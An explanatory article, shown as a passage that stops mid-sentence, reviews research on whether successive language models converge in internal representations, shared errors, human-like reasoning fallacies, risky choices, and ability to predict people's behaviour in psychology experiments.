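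similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

Things count as similar here if they occur together more often than they would by chance. If pictures and text each preserved all the information about the events behind them, both would give the same similarities. Real pictures and text lose some of that information. A sentence can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Still, when Huh and colleagues used images and language separately to work out which colours are similar, both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

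The colour result suggests how convergence among models could also bring them closer to people, if human brains approximate the same representation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives testable predictions from this assumption, including that larger models, and models trained on more tasks, should match brain recordings better. The evidence on size is mixed for both vision networks and language models. Huh and colleagues also note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning. Models could therefore converge on human-like thinking because their designers aim for it, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

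### How much of the convergence is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers produce more chance matches, as in the comparisons with brain scans. Researchers also usually report the best match between a layer of one network and a layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs that could score high by chance, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

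To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that the picture of one thing went with the caption of another, and again recorded the best match between any two layers. Repeating this many times showed how high scores get by luck. With τ as the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(original score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ.

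Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

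In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the neighbour score differs from measures like CKA in two ways at once, because it compares only nearby items and ignores distances. They devised a score that also ignores distances but covers the whole set. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that both networks shared. This score also rose with the models' ability after the correction, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbours.

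The trend weakened when You and colleagues required distances to match as well. They multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ)

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ, a different quantity from Gröger and colleagues' threshold, sets how strict the comparison is. If one network puts owl and parrot twice as far apart as the other does, the link counts as half a match when τ is 1 and as practically nothing when τ is 0.01. At 0.01, even a 1% difference in distance reduces a match to 0.37. That is a severe test, so the weak trend at strict settings doesn't rule out agreement on approximate distances.

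Even if models clearly converge, that wouldn't establish that they represent the world accurately. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to show this, because networks may learn the same misleading correlations from their data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to, and that measured similarity depends on the test inputs as well as the networks.

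### Shared mistakes

Language models also give increasingly similar wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency so that two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Their measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For two independent models that give the correct option average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, on questions with *m* options, the expected agreement is

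*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

If both probabilities are 0.7 and each question has four options, this is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The rest of the calculation is the same as for κ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Models that differ widely in accuracy can't agree very often, and grouping them by accuracy mostly avoids this limit. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

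Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many.

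Random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers try to include tempting wrong options, so people would also agree on many of their mistakes. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, strong models may also agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Neither study compared the models' wrong answers with people's, so the growing agreement could mean that models increasingly choose the wrong options that tempt people, or that they share errors few people would make.

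In extreme cases, nearly all models give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 models did. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

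Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another, because the grader won't catch errors it makes itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

### Answers to open-ended questions

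Most of these studies rank models by ability or size. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026) instead ordered 68 models from 12 companies by release date, from March 2023 to July 2026. They gave each model the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe, and 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They used a separate program to turn each response into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then measured the cosine distance between the vectors for different companies' responses to the same prompt, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction.

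They divided the release dates into nine periods. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the other requests it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models weren't driving the result, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

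Patel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the program converted a model's whole list of uses for an object into a single point. If newer models write longer or more uniformly organised lists, those points could move closer together even if the individual ideas are just as varied. The cause is also uncertain. Companies may train their models on much the same text, or train new models on the output of older ones. Either would make models more alike without bringing them closer to reality or to people.

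Unlike Patel and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2026) had human answers for comparison. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, they found that different models' responses resembled each other far more than different people's did. The study compared 22 models with 102 people on three verbal creativity tasks, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. If models already vary less than people and their answers are still becoming more alike, then models as a group are moving further from the human range of answers. An individual model could still become more human-like if models converge on answers that many people would give.

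## Reasoning errors and risky choices in successive models

Newer models increasingly make the same mistakes as each other, but the studies that found this didn't test whether people make those mistakes too. Psychologists have spent decades collecting problems that most people get wrong in the same way. Researchers can give a model the same problems they give people and see whether its wrong answers are the usual human ones. Successive models have become less prone to some human errors and more prone to others, and some have shown a bias more strongly than people do.

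### Trick questions before and after ChatGPT

If a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, the camera costs 20 cents. Many people say 40 cents, but then the potato would cost $1.40 and the pair $1.80. Puzzles like this make up the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. Psychologists often attribute the wrong answer to fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and the right one to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

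In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 such puzzles to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They also gave 455 people a few of the puzzles each. They used new puzzles because the famous ones were probably in the models' training data. They classified each answer as correct, an intuitive error (the wrong answer that the puzzle is designed to prompt) or another error.

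| | Intuitive errors | Correct | Other errors | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 21% | 15% | 64% | 57 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% | 15% | 33 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 58 |
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% | 0 |

The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the percentage of a model's answers that would have to change columns to match the human pattern. By this measure, successive models became more like humans and then less like them. ChatGPT-4 was about as far from humans as GPT-3-curie, but for the opposite reason.

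Models smaller than GPT-3-curie made intuitive errors less than 5% of the time because they hardly understood the puzzles. GPT-1 answered one puzzle with "a lot". The largest GPT-3 models understood enough to make these errors, and made them on 70% to 90% of the puzzles, well above the human rate. Intuitive errors suddenly became rare with ChatGPT.

One possible reason is that the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues asked them for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, so written reasoning explains little of the change. When the researchers told the older GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its other errors rose from 15% to 43%. Reasoning in steps therefore made its mistakes less common and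 less human-like.

Practice with similar puzzles is another possible explanation. GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on puzzles about something that doubles every day rose from 12% to 92% after it was shown seven solved examples. If the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days, for instance, it is half full after 59. A model that learned such rules in training could avoid the human error without reasoning better in general.

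Practice is a less likely explanation for the results on *semantic illusions*, which are questions with a hidden false assumption. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. Many people answer "Gaudí" without noticing that the church is in Barcelona. If a model gave that answer, the researchers asked it separately where the church is, and counted an intuitive error only if it answered correctly. GPT-3-davinci-003 made intuitive errors on 72% of these questions and got 18% right, while ChatGPT-3.5 got 74% right and ChatGPT-4 88%. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), reports that people made intuitive errors on 64% and got 26% right.

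The earlier version also argues that model size can't explain the sudden change, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training GPT-3-davinci-003 further for chat. That leaves post-training as a likely cause, although OpenAI published too little about it for anyone outside the company to be sure. People may also make the error partly out of politeness, since they often let a small slip pass to keep a conversation going, while a developer may well reward an assistant for correcting it.

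### Fallacies from ordinary reasoning

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, found that human-like errors increased across almost the same models. They compared GPT-3-davinci-003, which had made intuitive errors on 80% of Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles, with the later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as ChatGPT offered them in March 2023.

The 61 problems come from a book on the *erotetic* (question-based) *theory of reason*, which holds that people treat new information as raising a question, then settle it as directly as they can. One problem describes a hand of cards that contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. The hand also contains an ace. The task is to say what, if anything, follows.

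Most people conclude that the hand contains a queen. This is wrong, because a hand with an ace, a king and a jack fits both statements. The theory explains the error in three steps:

1. The first statement raises a question with two possible answers, "ace and queen" or "king and jack".
2. The second statement mentions an ace, which matches the first possibility, so the reasoner accepts that one and drops the other.
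3. The remaining possibility includes a queen, so the reasoner concludes that there is a queen.

A more careful reasoner would also ask whether the king-and-jack hand might contain an ace. That gives three possibilities: ace and queen; king, jack and ace; and king, jack and no ace. The first two contain an ace, but only the first has to include a queen, so it no longer follows that there is a queen.

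The same steps also produce correct conclusions. Suppose a hand that contains an ace must also contain a king. The possibilities are then "ace and king" and "no ace". Learning that there is an ace leaves only "ace and king", so there must be a king, and asking further questions doesn't change this. According to the theory, people's good and bad inferences come from one procedure. A model that learned this procedure from text full of correct reasoning would also learn the fallacies, so getting better at imitating human reasoning could lead it to make more human-like errors.

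Koralus and Wang-Maścianica posed each problem in two ways, with an open question ("What, if anything, follows?") and with a direct question about whether the conclusion predicted by the theory follows. The wording varied because some problems were about probability or decisions. The table below gives their results as numbers of problems out of 61, converted from percentages.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
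|---|---|---|---|
| Open question: all errors | 27 | 32 | 22 |
| Open question: human-like errors | 11 (18%) | 20 (33%) | 21 (34%) |
| Direct question: all errors | 32 | 29 | 17 |
| Direct question: human-like errors | 11 (18%) | 14 (23%) | 12 (20%) |

GPT-4 made almost twice as many human-like errors as GPT-3 on open questions, but there was no reliable change on direct ones. GPT-4 produced fallacies that it rejected when asked to check them, so the trend depends on how researchers ask. With only 61 problems, a few different answers could noticeably shift these figures. The scoring was also lenient toward GPT-3, since an answer counted as correct if it contained a correct statement anywhere, even if nonsense followed.

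If the theory is right about what causes the errors, models should make fewer of them when a prompt tells them to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. For GPT-3.5, this prompt prevented 14 of 17 fallacies, while a plain instruction to reason step by step prevented 4. For GPT-4, it prevented 7 of 19, while the plain instruction prevented 8. The evidence for the theory's explanation of the models' errors is therefore mixed.

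### Fewer human-like errors, but a larger share

Human-like errors can become rarer and still make up a larger share of a model's mistakes. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and makes the typical human error on 16 of them. Its successor gets 10 wrong and makes the human error on 7. There are fewer human-like errors, but their share of all errors has risen from 40% to 70%. The number matters to someone who wants correct answers, and the share matters to someone who wants to anticipate the remaining mistakes.

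The results were similar for Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's direct questions. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, total errors fell from 32 to 17 but the number of human-like errors barely changed, so the share of errors that were human-like rose from 34% to 71%.

The distinction doesn't reconcile these results with those from Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles, because there the share fell too. Intuitive errors were 84% of GPT-3-davinci-003's mistakes, 37% of ChatGPT-3.5's and none of ChatGPT-4's. The two studies' results therefore conflict for almost the same models, most likely because the studies used different problems. Each type of puzzle has a standard form with a simple rule, while the fallacies are more varied and many depend on how people ordinarily understand a word like "or". For example, someone who says "ace and queen, or king and jack" and then mentions an ace will often seem to be hinting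 at the first option.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested the theory on 38 models from many developers. A computer version of the erotetic theory generated 383 problems, all chosen because the theory predicts a fallacy. To avoid familiar wording, the researchers set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist working out the properties of "cosmic dust". The prompt also said that possibly nothing followed. For each model they calculated

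human-like share = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models with higher ratings there tended to have a larger human-like share, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the 19 models with available estimates of training computation, those trained with more computation also tended to have a larger human-like share (ρ = 0.49). Both correlations are moderate, and models with similar ratings could still differ a good deal.

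In the example with 40 and 10 errors, the human-like share of errors rises because other errors disappear faster than human-like ones. That can't be the main explanation here, because the higher-rated models were no more accurate on these problems (the correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.004). If the total number of errors stays the same and the human-like share grows, the models must be making more human-like errors and fewer of other kinds.

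The number of human-like errors should then rise as well, but Richardson, Kearns and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and how often it committed the predicted fallacies. The rise may have been too small to detect. Suppose weak and strong models both get 60 of 100 problems wrong, and the human-like share of those errors grows from 30% in weak models to 40% in strong ones. Human-like errors then rise from 18 to 24. The tested models' accuracy ranged from 19% to 92% for reasons unrelated to their ratings, and that variation could easily hide a difference of six errors.

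Oddly, stronger models were no more accurate, which the scoring may partly explain. Any answer that followed logically from the premises counted as correct, so a model could score by repeating a premise. If weaker models did this more often, their accuracy would overstate how well they reasoned. The researchers suggest that the test may have had a ceiling effect or that current training methods may have limits. They also capped the reasoning models at 2,400 tokens of thinking, which might have held some of them back.

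Reversing the order of the premises tested the theory more strictly. If the ace comes first, it has no question to answer yet, so the theory predicts fewer fallacies. People do make fewer, and so did most of the models. For example, the reversal turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers. This is better evidence of similarity than matching errors alone, because the models also avoided the error under conditions that help people avoid it. Even so, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues don't claim that models and people reason by the same process.

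The definition of "human-like" can also determine which model ranks as most human-like. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most of the models' wrong answers on a set of reasoning tasks were not the ones people give. GPT-3.5 showed human biases most often, but in only 21.7% of its responses. GPT-4 had the highest proportion of human-like responses, 73.3%, because the study also counted correct answers with sound reasoning as human-like. Under that definition, a model can become more human-like just by giving more correct, well-reasoned answers.

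### Gambles with points

Many decisions have no correct answer, because people can reasonably differ over how much risk to take. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a gambling task to four OpenAI models released between March 2023 and April 2025: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 sessions, which are not equivalent to results from 30 separate people because they are repeated runs of the same program. The human comparison group was 747 young adults who had done a visual version of the task in an earlier study.

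A session had 90 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In a third of the choices, every outcome was a gain or zero, and in another third, every outcome was a loss or zero. In the remaining *mixed* choices, the player could either keep their current points or accept a gamble that might win or lose points.

Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to each player's choices to separate several influences on them. For a gamble that wins *G* points or loses *L*, it gives the value

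*V* = 0.5 × *G*^α − 0.5 × λ × *L*^α

λ measures *loss aversion*, or how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. At λ = 1 they count the same. The exponent α allows large amounts to count less than proportionally, and leaving it at 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

A gamble with equal chances of winning 40 points or losing 20 gains 10 points on average, and the alternative is a certain zero. With GPT-3.5's λ of 2.72, the gamble's value in the formula is 20 − 27.2 = −7.2, so a player with that λ would tend to refuse. With GPT-4.1's λ of 0.57, the value is 20 − 5.7 = 14.3, so a player with that λ would tend to accept. The second player would even lean towards a gamble that wins 40 or loses 54, which loses 7 points on average but has a value of 20 − 15.4 = 4.6.

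The formula then turns values into a probability of gambling:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × (*V* of the gamble − *V* of the certain option)))

Choices are less random when μ is higher. If the gamble is worth 10 more than the certain option, a player with μ = 0.1 takes it 73% of the time and a player with μ = 0.5 takes it over 99% of the time.

When only gains are possible, another number, β, measures *approach bias*, an attraction to gambling whatever the values are. If β is positive, the probability of gambling becomes (1 − β) × *P* + β, so a β of 0.2 raises a 50% chance to 60%. If β is negative, the probability becomes (1 + β) × *P*, so a β of −0.2 lowers it to 40%. A separate *avoidance bias* works the same way when only losses are possible.

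The table compares each model with people. "Same" means the researchers found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of gambling | lower | lower | lower | same |
| Rate of gambling in mixed choices | lower | same | higher | higher |
| Approach bias | lower | lower | lower | same |
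| Avoidance bias | higher | higher | higher | same |
| Loss aversion | higher | same | same | lower |
| Randomness of choices | same | same | lower | lower |

The models' overall rate of gambling converged with people's, but GPT-4.1 took mixed gambles more often than people did, it was much less loss averse, and its choices were less random. The approach bias didn't move steadily towards people. It fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then rose to the human level in GPT-4.1.

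Loss aversion fell throughout, from above the human level to about the same level and then below it. The models therefore became more like people on this measure, then less like them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models weigh losses less heavily because post-training rewards mathematically sound advice. This would explain a fall towards λ = 1, where gains and losses count equally, but not a fall to 0.57, where losses count less than gains, the opposite of the human bias. The true value could be even lower, because the fitting procedure couldn't go below 0.5 and an average of 0.57 means that most sessions were close to that limit.

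The stakes also differed, because people received a bonus that depended on their performance, while the models' points had no monetary value. Weaker loss aversion in a text-based game may therefore not carry over to advice about someone's savings. These trends also come from only one task and one developer's models, so they may not hold for other tasks or models.

Every two or three choices, players also rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The models' ratings show how they report moods, but don't establish whether they have them. All four models gave higher baseline ratings than people, with no significant change across generations. Wins and losses affected later ratings for longer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in people, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close to the human pattern.

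### Biases stronger than people's

A model can also show a human bias more strongly than people do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 realistic moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when a dilemma set self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma set the best overall consequences against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, meaning that they favoured doing nothing over acting more often than people did.

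A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found a bias that people didn't have, which was that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question. For example, a model may contradict itself by answering "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague's mistake and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases remained when the researchers used more naturalistic dilemmas.

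A stronger bias doesn't make a model more human-like. If people favour inaction in 60% of cases, a model that favours it in 90% is as far from them as one that favours it in 30%. GPT-3-davinci-003 also made more intuitive errors than people, and GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than the human gamblers. Both biases shrank in later models. Cheung and colleagues compared different models rather than following one family over time, so their results don't show whether omission bias will shrink too.

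In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models amplify human bias, and do so more with each generation. They focus mainly on social and cognitive biases that are often covert. Their claim may hold for these biases but can't hold for bias in general, because intuitive errors on trick questions almost disappeared and loss aversion fell.

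One way to reconcile such findings is to separate tasks with correct answers from tasks that depend on preferences. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases. GPT-4 was more accurate where there was an objective solution, but showed stronger human-like biases where the answer depended on preference. This makes sense if post-training corrects mistakes that a checker can identify but doesn't change preferences. The gambling results don't quite fit, because loss aversion became more human-like by weakening, from above the human level in GPT-3.5 to about that level in GPT-4.

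Models may also copy biases described in text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen how other people had behaved in situations where the behaviour clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The models still shifted towards the reported behaviour, as if it were a recommendation. They also picked up biases from reports of biased behaviour, so Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers about bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. A later model trained on more psychology could therefore make more human-like choices without thinking in a more human-like way. The same training could also help it recognise a well-known reasoning problem and avoid the usual error.

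### Evidence from 2026

The comparisons above cover only models released by spring 2025. More recent work suggests that the split between different kinds of error has lasted, although this work mostly doesn't repeat the earlier tests on successive models.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. One task was the Wason selection task, in which a person chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. In one version, the rule is that a card with an E on one side has a 4 on the other, and the visible sides are E, C, 4 and 5. Most people don't choose the 5, although an E on its back would break the rule. The models were significantly more accurate than people in every language, except for ChatGPT in Russian.

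The same models still showed signs of the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Their answers to questions about word frequency varied with the language of the prompt. They therefore avoided a classic human error on a problem with a definite logical solution but showed a human-like bias when they had to estimate. This only loosely matches the split between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because word frequency also has a correct answer, though one that is hard to work out by reasoning.

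*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) examines the effect of having models reason more before they answer. It notes that most earlier studies didn't vary the amount of reasoning. One study it reviews found behaviour consistent with human biases in 18% to 57% of cases across a broad set of models. In that study, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were less susceptible to *framing*, where different descriptions of the same choice lead to different decisions. They had no comparable advantage on other biases, so training a model to reason may reduce this bias without reducing the others.

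*The Long Road to the Same Answer* also notes that studies don't always distinguish a bias that disappears from one that reverses. For example, if people take a gamble more often when its description emphasises the possible gain, an unbiased model would take it equally often however it was described. A model that took it less often when the gain was emphasised would have a new bias. Both models would score low on a test that only counts human-like responses, so a developer who relied on that score could mistake the new bias for good judgement.

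## Predicting what people do in experiments

Researchers can test how well a model predicts people's behavior by giving it the record of a real experiment and checking how much probability it gave to each response the participant made. Unlike a count of human-like errors, this method captures differences among the people who avoid the error, and it applies to questions with no wrong answer. These studies provide the most direct evidence on successive generations of models. Their results depend heavily on whether researchers test a base model or the assistant that developers made from it.

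### Scoring a model on a transcript

The largest such test uses Psych-201, a collection that Binz and colleagues introduced in their 2026 study of post-training. It holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Researchers contributed the data after a public call. Each entry is a transcript of one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one session, the participant had to press E if a word existed in English and R if it didn't. This person correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but also pressed R for "seaplane". To score well on the "seaplane" response, a model has to predict the participant's mistake rather than the correct answer.

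The model reads the transcript up to a response and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Its score for that response is the surprisal of what the participant did, calculated as for words in a text. The model then sees the real response and moves on to the next one. The average over *n* responses is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), and lower is better:

NLL = −(1/*n*) × sum of log P(each response, given everything before it)

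If 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B, three models might score as follows:

| Probability the model gives to A | Score when a person chooses A | Score when a person chooses B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first two models give the same option the highest probability, so both correctly predict the choices of 70% of people. The second still scores worse than a coin toss, because it gives almost no probability to the option that the other 30% choose. No model that is given only the question can average less than 0.61. A model that is also given a participant's earlier choices can sometimes do better, since a person who has chosen B five times may well choose it again.

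### The gap between base models and assistants

Binz and colleagues tested Qwen, Olmo and Meta's Llama, three model families with openly published parameters. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version did. This was true whether the model was post-trained to follow instructions, to reason or to accept images.

They report the size of the difference as *Cohen's d*:

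*d* = (post-trained model's average NLL − base model's average NLL) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much the scores for individual responses vary. Binz and colleagues calculated *d* for each experiment and averaged the results. The mean was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models.

Across Qwen's generations, base models improved while the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions grew:

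| Generation | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small, and even the Qwen3.5 gap is below the *d* of 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. If the scores of the assistant and its base model followed bell curves with the same spread, a random score from the Qwen3.5 assistant would be worse than a random score from its base model about 55% of the time. For Qwen2 it would be 51%, and 50% would mean no difference. The values are low partly because some responses are far easier to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large. A shift that matters in practice can therefore have a small *d*.

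A widening gap also doesn't mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones. For example, suppose a base model scores 1.70 and its assistant 1.72, where lower is better, and the next base model scores 1.60 and its assistant 1.68. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.08, but the new assistant predicts people better than the old one. The Qwen result is evidence that post-training now reduces similarity to humans more than it used to, but not that assistants are becoming less humanlike.

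The trend comes from one developer's models. Nobody can run the same test on the most widely used assistants, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind them. The Qwen generations also differ in size as well as age. The best predictor in the study was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with an average NLL of 1.557, and Alibaba has not released base models that large in the latest generations. A model would get that score if it gave every response people gave a probability of about 21%. Some tasks ask for a typed word instead of a choice between two keys, so 21% is a better result than it may seem.

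"Base model" may also not mean the same thing in every generation, because developers can include instructions with example answers, or conversations with older chatbots, in the text that a base model learns from. A recent base model might then already be partly an assistant, and comparing it with its post-trained version would miss some of the effect of assistant training. The improvement in newer base models may also come from training on published descriptions of the same experiments, or on Psych-101, the smaller public collection that Psych-201 extends. Their training data would then cover the tasks and the usual results, though not the participants in the test set.

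### Overconfidence and other explanations

Post-training tends to make a model more certain of its answers, so assistants might do badly partly because they are overconfident, like the model that gave A a probability of 0.99. Binz and colleagues also found that, in the experiments with a fixed set of options, assistants named people's actual choices less often than base models did. Greater certainty alone would leave each model's favourite answer unchanged, so post-training must also change which answers models expect.

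The check does not show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence. Researchers could test this by flattening each assistant's probabilities by whichever single factor gives it the best score, then measuring the remaining gap.

Assistants predicted people even less well when Binz and colleagues divided the prompt into turns of a conversation, as assistants normally receive text, than when the prompt was a plain transcript. So the result can't be explained by the plain transcript confusing them.

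The loss appeared in every kind of experiment but was largest in studies of reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them. This fits the finding that intuitive errors disappeared between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which also seems to have resulted from post-training. Other researchers have found that instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting reading times. But instruction tuning made models' judgements of which concepts are alike more human-like, so post-training doesn't reduce every kind of similarity to humans.

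Telling models about a participant hardly helped them predict what that person would do. Binz and colleagues added an interview before each transcript that gave details such as the person's age, gender, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnoses. This changed *d* by between −0.02 and 0.02, and the benefit was negligible even in studies of child development, where age is known to affect responses. Such descriptions may still make a simulated population look more realistic overall.

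### What people approve of and what they do

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, propose a reason why post-training changes the answers that models predict people will give. A *normative* theory is about what people should do, and a *descriptive* one is about what they actually do. Post-training rewards replies that human raters approve of, which are usually cooperative, fair and sensible. People in a long negotiation also bluff, bear grudges and punish the other side even when they end up worse off themselves. If post-training makes a model predict the behaviour that raters approve of, it should predict people well when they behave as they should and badly when they don't.

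To test this, Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In each of the 20 rounds of the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer about a product that may or may not be good. The other games were a price negotiation and two classic games with two choices per player, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

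For each decision, the researchers gave the model the game so far and recorded the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". They then correlated those probabilities with what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over several rounds | 32 | 4 |
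| Negotiation over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Two-choice games played ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models predicted people better in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. The count excludes pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers, or in which neither model predicted people even moderately well, but base models still did better under a wide range of cut-offs. Their lead also tended to grow with model size. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. These differences are sizeable, unlike the small effects in Psych-201.

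The results reversed for single decisions. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better on 2,416 games that people played only once, and on 1,001 choices between lotteries such as a 60% chance of $10 and an 80% chance of $7. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. From the second round on, base models did better, winning 82 to 4 in bargaining. This reversal within games is the best evidence, because the game and the players stay the same and only the history changes.

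In the games played once, people's choices were fairly close to the *Nash equilibrium*, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone (the correlation was 0.62). Post-trained models' predictions were closer to that solution than base models' were (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28, respectively).

Shapira and colleagues connect this to the mathematics of training on ratings. In theory, that training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

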